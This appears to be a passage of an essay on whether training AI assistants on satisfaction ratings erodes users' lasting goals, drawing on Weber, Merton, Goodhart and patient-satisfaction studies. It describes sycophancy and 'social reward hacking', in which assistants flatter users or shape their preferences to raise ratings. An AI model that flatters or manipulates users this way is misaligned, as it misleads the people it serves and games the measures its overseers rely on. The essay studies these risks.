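# Whether optimizing AI assistants for user satisfaction erodes the ends users actually hold

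## What would it mean for a satisfying assistant to erode a user's ends?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that takes requests in everyday language and answers them or carries out tasks. Companies train assistants, and choose which version to release, partly on signs that people like the answers. This is mostly sensible, since people tend to like answers that help them. But an answer can please someone without helping them, and an assistant's influence may extend beyond a single bad answer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people might come to turn to assistants even when choosing life goals, and that the technology could end up influencing "who we want to be and to become". That possibility leaves open whether an assistant built to please would lead people toward the goals they hold on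 reflection or away from them.

Suppose someone is learning Spanish to talk with their partner's family and practises with an assistant most evenings. One evening they type *soy aburrido*, hoping to say "I'm bored". Spanish has two verbs for "to be", and they have picked the wrong one, so the sentence means "I'm boring". The assistant can correct the mistake. It can also say that the sentence is great and the learner is making wonderful progress, which is nicer to read than a correction. Or it can offer to translate everything the learner and the family want to tell each other, so that the learner no longer needs Spanish to talk with them. The learner might give a thumbs-up to the praise because they enjoy the approval, or to the offer because it is convenient.

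An *end* is something a person aims at for its own sake or as a lasting goal. Talking with the family is the learner's end, while feeling competent at ten o'clock on a Tuesday night is a passing want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's written guidance for its model, similarly distinguishes a user's "immediate desires" from the "final goals" behind them. For example, someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work.

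Companies cannot observe the learner's end directly, so they use *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for a goal that is hard to measure. One proxy is a *satisfaction signal*, which is any recorded sign that a user is pleased, such as a thumbs-up, a preferred answer or a survey score. Another is *engagement*, or measured use, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Engagement is weak evidence of pleasure, let alone of benefit, because people go back to many things they don't much enjoy.

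### Poor service, displacement and erosion

Suppose the learner enjoys the praise and rates it highly, but the lessons are bad. The learner still muddles the verbs, and the family can't understand them at lunch. They want exactly what they wanted before, though, and work at it every evening. This is *poor service*: the assistant earns a good signal but does not advance the user's end. Flattering teachers have long failed their pupils in this way, and a learner who found out would be annoyed and look for a better teacher.

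In a different case, the learner still wants to talk with the family, and would tell a friend so, but drifts into spending the evening hour collecting praise for sentences they already find easy, or sending the family polished messages that the assistant wrote. This is *displacement*, in which the user still holds the end but acts on an easier or measured substitute. It can happen even when nothing is wrong with the service, and the messages may be in perfect Spanish.

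*Erosion* occurs when a user's end itself weakens or turns into something else, in a way the user would not endorse on reflection. After a year of effortless translation, the learner might no longer care much about speaking to the partner's mother without a phone on the table. Or the learner might have come to think of "talking with the family" as exchanging correct messages with them. Because a learner in this state may have no complaint about the assistant, erosion would be more troubling than a bad lesson or a wasted evening, and much harder to show.

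These claims are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to mistaken inferences. Proof that praise produces bad Spanish would not show whether any learner had come to want something different. Erosion also doesn't require poor service, since a translator that makes no mistakes might do more to weaken the wish to learn than one that makes many.

In another version of the story, the learner thinks it over with the partner. The family lives an ocean away and visits once a year, everyone already uses the translation app and enjoys its blunders, and the learner would rather spend the evenings on the cello. So the learner gives up Spanish and keeps the app. The app's convenience contributed to the loss of a lasting goal, but this is a change of mind rather than erosion because the choice has *reflective endorsement*, the approval a person would give after informed thought, away from the pull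 of the moment.

Losing a skill, then, is not enough to establish harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how using Claude might disempower people, gives the example of someone who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill but is no less able to live by their values. Askell and colleagues apply much the same test to dependence on Claude. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", and note that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. They treat the case differently if the person has expressed a desire to improve their abilities. The Spanish learner expressed that desire on the first evening but, after the talk with the partner, no longer has it.

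A company could log every tap in its app and still be unable to tell the learner who changed their mind from the learner whose end eroded. Both send the same translated messages, leave the same good ratings and have the same trouble with verbs.

One way to make reflective endorsement more exact is to ask how people judge their interactions with an assistant afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for governing how preferences change as people interact with AI, defines a quantity for this, $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$. It measures how dissatisfied a person would be, looking back, with the whole path of their interactions, $\tau$, given the preferences they hold at the end, $\theta_T$. It is high when they can see a readily available alternative that they would have preferred, and the proposal limits how much of this dissatisfaction to tolerate.

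The measure catches the learner who regrets a year of flattery. Taken alone, though, it would miss the most thorough erosion, because a learner who has stopped caring about Spanish will find nothing to regret. To endorse the change, a person must therefore also know how it came about and weigh it against what they wanted before. Philosophers disagree about whose verdict should count when the earlier and later selves conflict, but this minimum condition is enough to distinguish the two learners, because the one who talked it over with the partner has already met it.

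### How satisfaction gets into an assistant

To build an assistant, developers first pre-train a large neural network on an enormous body of text until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. This model can continue a Spanish lesson, but it will continue a bad lesson as readily as a good one. Developers then usually train it to answer in the style of ideal examples written by people or existing models.

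Next, people read two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Since nobody can read millions of answers, developers train a second model, called a *preference model*, on these choices to predict which answer people will prefer. In reinforcement learning, the assistant then produces answers, the preference model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

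Suppose replies to *soy aburrido* go through this process. If the people comparing them choose the warm reply slightly more often than the correction, the preference model will tend to score warmth above correction in similar cases, and training will push the assistant toward warmth. How far it goes depends on how hard the developers optimize. The people choosing may know no Spanish, and they won't be at lunch with the user's family. The resulting tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement is called *sycophancy*.

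Ratings from ordinary users can enter at the same point. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also lists the questions that OpenAI tries to capture in its rewards, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether "users like them". It does not give their relative weights, which matter a good deal.

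User satisfaction can also shape an assistant after training. Before a full release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives a candidate version to a small number of users and compares it with another version on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This is selection rather than training, but the effect can be similar. A company that never used ratings as a reward, but kept releasing whichever of two versions people liked better, would still be optimizing for being liked, though more slowly.

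Return visits belong to this later stage too. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that it cares more about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the grounds that a return shows the product was useful enough to come back to. That inference is shaky for the Spanish learner, who might stop coming after learning enough Spanish but would return before every family call if still dependent on translation. OpenAI partly concedes this by saying that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but it does not apply the same reasoning to visits.

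Human approval is now only part of the training signal, and much of the rest comes from written principles and automated graders. Claude's constitution, for example, says the model should avoid both sycophancy and fostering excessive reliance. Anthropic reports that Claude uses the document to produce training material for later models, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI reorganized its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). An automated grader applying principles like these might well mark down the praise for *soy aburrido*, whatever the learner thought of it.

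So user approval isn't the only thing that shapes a current assistant, but the written principles haven't settled what it ought to serve. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They also describe researchers replacing human annotators with synthetic data and model judges, and worry that this leaves people fewer ways to contest a system's values. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom list Anthropic as their affiliation, still describe human feedback as central to this later training. They add that most preference data captures only short-term preferences.

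### What evidence each claim would need

The evidence for poor service is outcomes measured separately from ratings. For example, one could randomly assign Spanish learners to an assistant that praises them or one that corrects them, collect their ratings, and three months later have a Spanish speaker who doesn't know which assistant they used assess each learner in conversation. If the higher-rated assistant produced worse speakers, that would show it had served those learners poorly. Researchers have begun to run shorter versions of this test on other tasks. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) randomly assigned participants to assistants with different degrees of sycophancy to compare how they judged the assistant with what they thought or produced afterwards. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared ways for an AI to explain itself to people evaluating information. The style that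 improved accuracy most ranked third in preference, so a company choosing by preference would have passed it over.

Detecting displacement requires comparing what a person does with what they say they want. For the learner, this would mean asking about the goal at the start and again later, and recording how many hours in between went to halting conversation and how many to polished messages. Most of that activity happens outside the chat window, so chat logs show only a little of it.

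Sharma and colleagues ran automated classifiers on 1.5 million Claude conversations from mid-December 2025. In 0.018% of them, the classifiers found signs that users had acted against their own values. In a typical case, someone sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back with a remark like "it wasn't me". The person still held their values but had acted against them, which is consistent with displacement, although one regretted message doesn't establish a changed habit. The figure is probably a lower bound, because people who regret a message may not return to the chat to say so.

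Erosion requires the hardest evidence to get, a record of the person's values over time. Researchers would have to ask people about their ends before they start using an assistant and repeatedly afterwards. They would also need a comparison group, because many people lose interest in learning Spanish without using an assistant. To distinguish erosion from a change of mind, they would then have to show the people whose ends shifted their original answers, explain what seems to have caused the shift, and ask whether they stand by the result.

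Findings about how people feel don't establish that their ends have eroded. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people who used a sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used a neutral one. If the learner reacted the same way, they would enjoy family lunches slightly less. That might in time weaken their wish to be there, but a study would have to measure that wish to find out.

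Sharma and colleagues also looked for users whose value judgements had diverged from their own values, and detected none in the December sample. They warn against reading much into this, because they examined one conversation at a time and relied on users saying that they recognised the harm. Their definition is a more serious limit for studying erosion, because it takes a person's values as fixed and covers only judgements that depart from them. Erosion changes the values themselves, so a judgement that fits the new values would go undetected.

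The wider research has the same gap. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe how erosion might happen through "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that raise short-term rewards, such as ratings or longer conversations, but harm long-term well-being. They also point out that much of what scientists know about people and computers comes from single-session experiments, and that it is still hard to tell legitimate changes of preference from undue influence.

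Ratings can't fill the gap either. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those in which people had acted against their values, often with regret, received fewer thumbs-up than average, while those in which people had adopted false beliefs received more. Users gave lower ratings for harm they had noticed, but a learner may not notice that their end has eroded.

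## What does Weber's distinction between formal and substantive rationality contribute?

An institution can calculate very well and still serve people badly. The sociologist Max Weber gave this old complaint lasting terms, formal and substantive rationality, in *Economy and Society*, which was unfinished when he died in 1920. The relevant chapter appeared in English in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1947). The chapter is about economies, and largely about money, so applying it to an AI assistant that praises a user's bad Spanish takes some work.

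### Calculation and what it is for

Weber defines the *formal rationality* of economic action as the amount of calculation that is technically possible and that people actually carry out. An economy is more formally rational the more fully people express their needs, and the means of meeting them, in numbers. The numbers need not be sums of money, though he thinks money allows the most exact calculation.

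Weber's main example is capital accounting. A business puts a money value on everything it owns at the start of a period and again at the end, and the difference is its profit or loss. It also estimates what each venture will earn before starting and checks the estimate afterwards. He finds an early form among merchants who carried other people's goods abroad to sell. To divide the profit, the merchant and the backer had to agree on what the venture was worth when it began and when it finished.

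*Substantive rationality* is how well economic activity provides a given group of people with goods, judged by some set of ultimate values. Even perfect accounts of a grain merchant's profits would not show whether the trade had fed the town. Weber points out that production for profit responds only to wants that people have the money to satisfy, so a hungry family with no money does not appear in the merchant's accounts.

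Feeding everyone is also only one of many possible standards. Weber mentions equality, pleasure and social distinction, and adds that an economy might be judged by how well it preserves a class hierarchy or strengthens a state for war. He sees no limit in principle to the number of such standards and declines to choose among them. The description "substantively rational" is therefore incomplete until someone adds by which values and for whom, and it does not by itself express approval.

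*Max Weber's Types of Rationality* (Kalberg, 1980) uses the term "radical perspectivism" for Weber's view that a way of life is rational or irrational only from a particular standpoint. Hedonists and ascetics, for example, find each other's lives irrational. Likewise, someone who values pleasant evenings most could call the flattering Spanish assistant a success, while someone who thinks families should talk without a machine on the table could call it a failure. Asking whether assistants erode the ends their users hold means judging assistants by the users' own standard. That choice is reasonable, but a company's shareholders might choose a different standard.

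### Institutions and the people in them

This distinction is easily confused with Weber's distinction between instrumental and value rationality, which describes how individuals act. In his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Talcott Parsons explains that a value-rational person pursues a single absolute value regardless of what they must sacrifice, while an instrumentally rational person weighs several values and limits their pursuit of each according to how much it would sacrifice the others. A learner who practises Spanish every night out of duty to their family, whatever the consequences, is value-rational, while one who weighs Spanish against the cello is instrumentally rational.

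Neither description covers the company that built the assistant. The social theorist Jon Elster makes this point in a chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (Turner, 2000), where he argues that formal and substantive rationality belong to institutions. An economic, legal or bureaucratic system is formally rational when its procedures make it calculable and predictable. It is substantively rational when it systematically pursues some substantive end, such as a particular distribution of income. Substantive rationality also differs from value-rationality, because a substantively rational institution is guided by consequences, which a value-rational person disregards. A language school, for example, is guided by consequences when it changes its methods because its graduates can't hold a conversation.

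The correction separates the quality of a process from the motives of those who run it. Even if every engineer at an AI company cares about the Spanish learner, the company might still release whichever version scores best. Elster notes that an institution of either kind needs staff who will do what it requires, and that they may act out of duty or to advance their careers.

Kalberg, who surveyed Weber's scattered uses of "rationality", also separates the types of rationality from the types of action, but less sharply. He finds four types of rationality. People are practically rational when they look for the most expedient way to deal with everyday difficulties, and theoretically rational when they try to master reality through abstract concepts. They are substantively rational when they order their actions by a cluster of values, and formally rational when they calculate by reference to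 universal rules. In this wider sense, even a friendship can be substantively rational if the friends hold to loyalty, compassion and mutual help.

Kalberg's version is useful for describing the learner rather than the company. A learner who spends evenings in halting practice for the family's sake is guided by a value. Reaching for the translator because it is the quickest way through lunch is practical rationality, which means accepting the situation as it is and looking for the easiest way to cope. Displacement often happens this way, with the learner choosing how to spend the evening by what is easiest.

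### Horkheimer's stronger claim

Max Horkheimer, a philosopher who helped found the Frankfurt School of social criticism, thought reason itself had undergone a worse change. *Eclipse of Reason* (Horkheimer, 1947) argues that people once expected reason to supply truths and norms to which everyone was answerable, but over a long period came to expect it only to coordinate means and ends in satisfying individual desires. His essay *End of Reason* sums up what remains as the "optimum adaptation of means to ends", as indispensable in modern war as in business. The book adds that this sort of reason loses its "power to discover and assert new kinds of content".

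An assistant that took every request as given and found the best means to it would fit Horkheimer's description well. If he is right, the learner risks more than losing interest in Spanish, because a person who always gets help with the goal they typed might lose the habit of asking whether it is worth having. They would then find it hard to revise any of their goals.

Horkheimer's complaint depends on reason being able to judge ends. Weber, on Kalberg's reading, denies that science can prove any values right, so he could not have told the learner that choosing the cello was a mistake. We can study erosion without deciding between Horkheimer and Weber, because the test of reflective endorsement leaves the verdict to the learner. But that test only works if people can still think about their ends, and Horkheimer feared they would lose that ability. His case is a history of ideas, so it cannot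 show that anyone has lost the ability by using an assistant. Talking to an assistant could even exercise that ability, for example if the learner had talked over the cello with Claude before raising it with the partner.

### From the account book to the preference model

Training an assistant on human preferences is close to capital accounting, and it is formally rational to a high degree. The preference model scores the warm reply to *soy aburrido* and the correction on one scale, as prices do for a cargo of wool and wine. The training software applies the same scorer to every reply, whoever the user is. Kalberg quotes Weber's phrase for this in a bureaucracy, "without regard to persons". Developers then compare scores before and after training, much as the merchant compares two balances, and an A/B test repeats the comparison on live users.

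A rise in the average score is compatible with the learner speaking better, speaking no better, or no longer caring about speaking at all. With ten times as many ratings, the company could measure more precisely how much people like the replies, but it still wouldn't know how lunch went, because the score is calculated without any information about lunch.

An obvious reply is that the company could test learners in conversation after three months and train on the results. This is compatible with Weber's account, since he also treats calculation "in kind", which uses quantities of actual goods instead of money, as a rational technique. But someone first has to decide that conversation is what matters, rather than grammar or enjoyment, and they could not derive that decision from the old ratings. The conversation test would also produce a score, and one could ask again whether that score captures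 what matters. It might be a far better score than the ratings, but Weber's distinction treats all scores alike, so it can't be used to judge how much better, which is much of the practical problem.

Weber also gives a reason to be careful about what ratings measure. When he contrasts business accounts with household budgets, he writes that the consumer directs production in economic theory, but that in practice the entrepreneur to a large degree "awakens" and "directs" the consumer's wants. The learner may never have thought of wanting everything translated until the assistant offered to do it, so a thumbs-up for the offer may record a want that the offer helped to create. This is about as close as Weber's discussion of accounting comes to the erosion of users' ends, but it is a passing remark, and he gives no evidence for it. A new want also doesn't have to weaken an old one, since people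 can enjoy a translator and go on learning the language.

### Weber among the algorithms

Other scholars have already applied Weber to computing. In *Digital Weberianism*, Muellerleile and Robertson (2018) find strong traces of Weber's bureau in digital technology and reject the idea that it has broken with bureaucracy. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) compare machine learning with traditional bureaucracy because both classify people and things, though in very different ways. These comparisons support treating a training process as an institution, which Elster's reading requires. A preference model is more like an office that handles every case by one procedure than like a person making up their mind.

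Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond (2020), in *Insights from "the machine stops" to better understand rational assumptions*, examine algorithmic decisions through a 1909 short story by E. M. Forster. Its characters live underground and depend on a Machine for everything, including conversation. Kuno asks his mother, Vashti, to visit him so that they can talk without the Machine between them. Lindebaum and colleagues read Vashti as embodying formal rationality and Kuno as embodying the capacity for substantive rationality. Seele (2021), in *The Long Shadow of Fatalism*, objects that nothing in the story rules out a Machine run on pneumatic post, and that the real theme is a civilization falling apart. He accepts that the essay's account of rationality holds independently of the story. The story illustrates the Spanish learner's predicament but cannot show that it is common.

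Two of the same scholars develop the argument without Forster in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* (Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum). The paper distinguishes "reckoning", which processes data by formal rationality, from judgment. Reckoning can only treat values as data fixed in advance, whereas judgment includes working out which values matter. The learner's talk with the partner was judgment in this sense, because the learner may not have known how much the cello mattered until they talked. Moser and colleagues fear that people who mistake reckoning for judgment will let it take over, and that this will impoverish their morality, because decisions shape moral norms as well as express them. If this happens, it would be one way that users' ends erode. The paper argues for this from the nature of reckoning and judgment and does not measure anyone's values.

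Nishant, Schneckenberg and Ravishankar (2024) take a more empirical approach in *The formal rationality of artificial intelligence-based algorithms and the problem of bias*. They asked why algorithms make biased or foolish decisions even when the data contain little bias. According to a summary by Rennes School of Business, where Schneckenberg is a professor, they analysed 22 datasets of user comments, some of them from chatbots in financial services, and also examined an AI tool for moral judgment. They conclude that algorithms sort such material mechanically through mathematical optimization and lose the context that gives it meaning. They would leave standard financial reports to algorithms and have people oversee medical diagnosis.

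Nishant and colleagues study bias, so their findings bear only indirectly on satisfaction. Their diagnosis, a lack of common sense, is also dated, because a current assistant can readily explain why a thumbs-up from a learner who still muddles the verbs is poor evidence of learning. If common sense were the whole problem, better models would fix it. On Elster's institutional reading, the problem lies in what the company rewards. Even an assistant that understood the learner's end perfectly would drift toward praise if praise scored higher.

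### What formal rules are good for

Calculation can limit favouritism, so Weber's distinction should not be read as a case against it. Kalberg contrasts the formal rules of a bureaucracy with the personal favour of a lord of the manor, who could grant or refuse requests as he liked. Similarly, an examiner with a fixed marking scheme has less room than a private tutor to go easy on a charming pupil, or on one whose parents pay well. A company that stopped scoring its AI assistants would still have to choose which one to release, and might base the choice on one person's taste.

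Elster stresses that substantively rational institutions also exclude caprice and favour. They act for a stated purpose and can give reasons that others may dispute. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec seem to move in this direction, since each states publicly what the assistant is supposed to serve. When an automated grader applies such principles, it turns them back into scores. Weber's account of law, as Bezes, Billows and colleagues (2021) present it in *Introduction. For a sociology of rationalization*, describes a similar movement between formal and substantive rationality. Lawyers work to make the law more abstract and consistent, while outside groups press ethical, practical and political demands on it with little concern for consistency, and neither effort is ever completed.

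However, the preference model protects users less than a law protects citizens. A citizen can look up a statute and appeal to it, but a user cannot look up the rule that scored warmth above correction, because it is contained in a great mass of learned numbers. The company gets something it can calculate with, while the user gets little of the predictability that makes formal rules attractive. Ratings also differ from the prices Weber had in mind. A buyer gives something up to pay a price, but a user gives up nothing to click thumbs-up, so a rating is weaker evidence of how much the person wants something. On the other hand, a poor user's rating can count as much as a rich user's, whereas in a market richer buyers have more influence because they can spend more.

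How pessimistic to be about this depends partly on how Weber is translated. In the 1947 English text, the requirements of formal and substantive rationality are "always in principle in conflict", however often they coincide in practice. Bezes and colleagues quote the 1978 edition, where the two are "always in principle separate things". If they conflict, more calculation should tend to mean some loss in values. If they are merely separate, success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. That weaker claim is enough reason to doubt that a well-liked assistant must be a helpful one.

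Weber thought formal and substantive rationality had coincided to a fairly high degree in the decades before he wrote, if the substantive standard was keeping as many people as possible at a minimum of subsistence. But he also thought that a planned economy, which sets out to meet needs directly, would have to give up much of the precision that money allows. A company that replaced ratings with three-month conversation tests would face a similar trade-off, because it would have fewer numbers, and they would arrive later and cost more.

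Bezes and colleagues object to readings in which Weber predicts an "iron cage" closing on every part of life, and they place Horkheimer's work with Theodor Adorno among the darker interpretations. In their account, Weber saw rationalization as an endless adjustment of means to ends that keeps producing new irrationalities and has no final state it must reach. Weber's work therefore doesn't support a prediction that people's ends will erode as companies optimize assistants more precisely.

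Weber's distinction helps us pose the question, but answering it requires observation. To find out whether economies run on money calculation kept people alive, Weber looked at the previous few decades. Finding out whether satisfaction scores serve the Spanish learner will require the same approach, starting with places where people lived under scores long before they had AI assistants.

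## What happened when hospitals and schools were judged by scores and satisfaction surveys?

Weber wrote mainly about what general rules and calculation allow an institution to achieve, while the American sociologist Robert Merton was more interested in how the same rules could defeat its purpose. In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957), he tells the story of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied to become a US citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau decided that his trip to Antarctica had broken his residence, although he had sailed under the American flag and stayed at a base called Little America.

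Merton attributes such decisions to how bureaucracies motivate their staff. An office that treats everyone alike needs officials who apply the rules reliably, so it rewards them with steady promotion and a pension and encourages strong feelings about duty. Officials gradually transfer those feelings from the aims of the office to its rules. Merton calls this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". He adds that people inside the group seldom fully notice it.

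Merton's "displacement" covers more than the sense used so far. A clerk who would like to help Balchen but follows the rule to protect a pension still holds the original end and acts on a substitute. A clerk who no longer cares whether deserving people become citizens, only whether the file is in order, has lost the end, which is closer to erosion. In both cases the clerk's goals shift, while Balchen wants citizenship as much as ever and gets poor service. Someone using an AI assistant is usually in Balchen's position, and the assistant is in the clerk's. So evidence that scores distort how doctors and teachers behave doesn't by itself show that scores distort what patients and students want.

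### From rules to numbers

The economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about statistics in the 1970s, while writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, in which any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities, according to the *Goodhart's Law* entry in FORRT's glossary of research terms. Strathern's version is catchier but more sweeping. Goodhart was describing how a relationship between two things tends to break down. For example, patients who like their doctors might tend to get better care, but that might stop being true once hospitals paid doctors to be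 liked.

The psychologist Donald Campbell added in a 1970s essay (reprinted as Campbell, 2011) that the damage can spread from the number to the process it measures. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote, even though the vote had much stronger safeguards. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census until shortly before he wrote. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

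Both laws imply that a correlation between a score and an outcome may not hold once rewards or penalties depend on the score. Most research on patient satisfaction reports correlations measured without such stakes.

### Do satisfied patients get better care?

By 2012, American health plans were using satisfaction surveys to evaluate doctors and set their bonuses. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) examined what later happened to the most satisfied patients. It used a national survey that follows people for two years, and included 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor or visited a clinic in the previous year. In the first year, these patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care overall from 0 to 10. Fenton and colleagues combined the answers, divided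 the patients into four groups by satisfaction and compared the groups' use of health care in the second year. They also checked death records for 36,428 of the patients, over an average of 3.9 years.

The most satisfied quarter of patients had 12% higher odds of hospital admission than the least satisfied quarter, although they were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department. Their care cost 8.8% more overall, and their prescription drugs cost 9.1% more. They died at a 26% higher rate (95% confidence interval, 5% to 53%).

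Very ill people may rely more on their doctors and be more grateful to them, which could explain why more satisfied patients had a higher death rate. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-reported health and earlier use of health care. When they repeated the analysis without patients who had rated their health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases, the difference in death rates grew to 44%.

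Fenton and colleagues propose overtreatment as the explanation. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that would do them little good, doctors often agree, and patients tend to be happier when they do. The unnecessary treatment can then cause harm. They cite earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to provide discretionary services, such as advanced scans for new back pain. They add that doctors sometimes have to raise unwelcome subjects, including drug abuse and the risks of a treatment the patient wants. If this explanation is right, the patients were poorly served in much the same way as the learner whom the assistant praises for *soy aburrido*. But the survey did not record what patients had asked for, so the study can't show that doctors were giving in to them.

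Critics quickly questioned the finding. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) gives several methodological reasons why it might be spurious. *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (Hays, 2015) argues that the effect is implausibly large, since it would make a good experience with a doctor more dangerous than a major chronic disease. Hays also presents a reanalysis of the same data by Xu and colleagues, who separated deaths that health care could have prevented from those it could not, such as deaths from late-stage pancreatic cancer. The most satisfied patients had a 26% higher rate of unpreventable deaths and a 23% higher rate of preventable ones.

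If bad care were killing satisfied patients, we would expect their higher death rate to appear mainly in deaths that care could have prevented. It appeared just as clearly in other deaths, which suggests that these patients were sicker in ways the survey didn't measure. When Xu and colleagues analyzed each survey question separately, only "spend enough time with you" had a statistically significant link to mortality, and doctors may well spend more time with patients who are dying. However, only 21% of the deaths were preventable, and the estimate for those deaths is too imprecise to rule out harm.

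Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), including several of the original researchers, returned to the question with a larger sample in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*. They followed 92,952 people and counted only deaths within two years of the survey. When they adjusted for age, sex, income and similar characteristics, satisfaction had no relationship with mortality. When they also adjusted for self-reported health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying. Further adjustment for smoking, disease and use of care made almost no difference. The link appeared only in women, and they suggest it may reflect characteristics of the women who are more satisfied.

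The adjustment for health may itself be part of the problem. A cheerful patient might overrate both the doctor and their own health, and so be sicker than a gloomier patient who reports the same health. Comparing the two would make satisfaction seem to raise the risk of death even if their doctors had behaved identically. Jerant and colleagues note that in most studies of outpatient visits, patients' characteristics explain more of the variation in satisfaction scores than doctors' characteristics do. Thumbs-up ratings of AI assistants probably also depend partly on who gives them.

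Reviews of the wider research show a more favourable link between patient satisfaction and health. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle and colleagues, 2013) summarized 55 studies and found that patients who reported better experiences generally had better health outcomes, safer care and better adherence to treatment. It counted 429 positive associations and 127 null results, and negative associations were rare. Patients who feel that a doctor is listening may disclose more, which helps with diagnosis, and may be more willing to take their medicine. In one analysis included in the review, the odds of following treatment were 1.62 times higher when doctors had been trained in communication. But a count of positive results doesn't show how strong the associations are, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no association.

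King, Ainley and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, reviewed 30 studies and found more mixed evidence. Seven studies found consistent positive links between experience and safety, 6 found none, and 17 had mixed results. No study linked a worse experience to safer care. King and colleagues, who work at the Picker Institute Europe, rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. None of the studies was a randomized trial, and all concerned hospitals and specialist care.

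The evidence on cost is mixed too. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* summarizes work by Tsai and colleagues, who found that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, spent $2,698 less on average for major surgery at hospitals with higher patient ratings. This does not fit well with the idea that hospitals generally raise satisfaction by providing extra treatment.

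On balance, a hospital that patients like is more likely to be good than bad. That isn't surprising, since a well-run ward can be both kind and careful. But paying staff for ratings alone gives them a reason to look for easier ways to raise the ratings, and the reviews mostly can't show how often that happens.

### The pain questions

The most public dispute over these measures was about HCAHPS, a survey of American hospital patients. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, ties part of hospitals' payment to a performance score. The survey made up 30% of that score in fiscal 2014, according to Hays. It included questions about how often patients' pain was well controlled and how often staff did "everything they could" to help with pain, according to the U.S. Pain Foundation. Doctors' organizations and members of Congress argued that these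 questions encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids at a time when many Americans were becoming addicted to them.

In 2016 CMS stopped counting the pain questions towards hospital payments. It said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions had influenced prescribing, but it wanted to remove any financial pressure on clinicians (CMS, 2016). New questions asked only whether staff had talked with patients about their pain and how to treat it. CMS then decided to drop those too, citing a presidential commission on opioids, a new law and the risk of encouraging overprescribing (CMS, 2018). The survey went from 32 questions to 29 for patients discharged from October 2019 onward (HCAHPS, 2019).

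CMS acted as a precaution, so this episode doesn't prove that satisfaction scores fuelled the opioid crisis, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Later research gives some reason to doubt that doctors needed to prescribe generously to keep their ratings up. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* describes a hospital that cut its average prescription after a hip operation from the equivalent of 33 oxycodone tablets to about 15. Patients' average rating of their pain control went from 4.78 out of 5 to 4.76. But only 25 patients answered after the change, and the ratings were so high to begin with that the survey might have missed a modest fall in pain relief.

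The evidence from emergency departments is just as thin. *Evaluation of Interventions to Reduce Opioid Prescribing* found four studies that reported patients' satisfaction with their prescriptions after efforts to reduce opioid prescribing. Two found no effect, one found a rise from 52% to 61%, and in the fourth only 1.9% of patients answered the survey.

If doctors did overprescribe to please patients, they may have been wrong about what pleases patients. AI training is less prone to that mistake. Doctors have to guess what will raise their ratings, but training software can try a huge number of replies and reinforce the ones that score well.

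Removing the pain questions avoided a possible distortion, but it also made CMS's survey a less complete account of what patients want from a hospital. Patients care a great deal about pain, and a hospital that leaves them in pain no longer loses points directly for it. The HCAHPS measures that will count towards payment in fiscal 2030 include communication with nurses and how restful the hospital is, but not pain.

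### Student ratings and the next course

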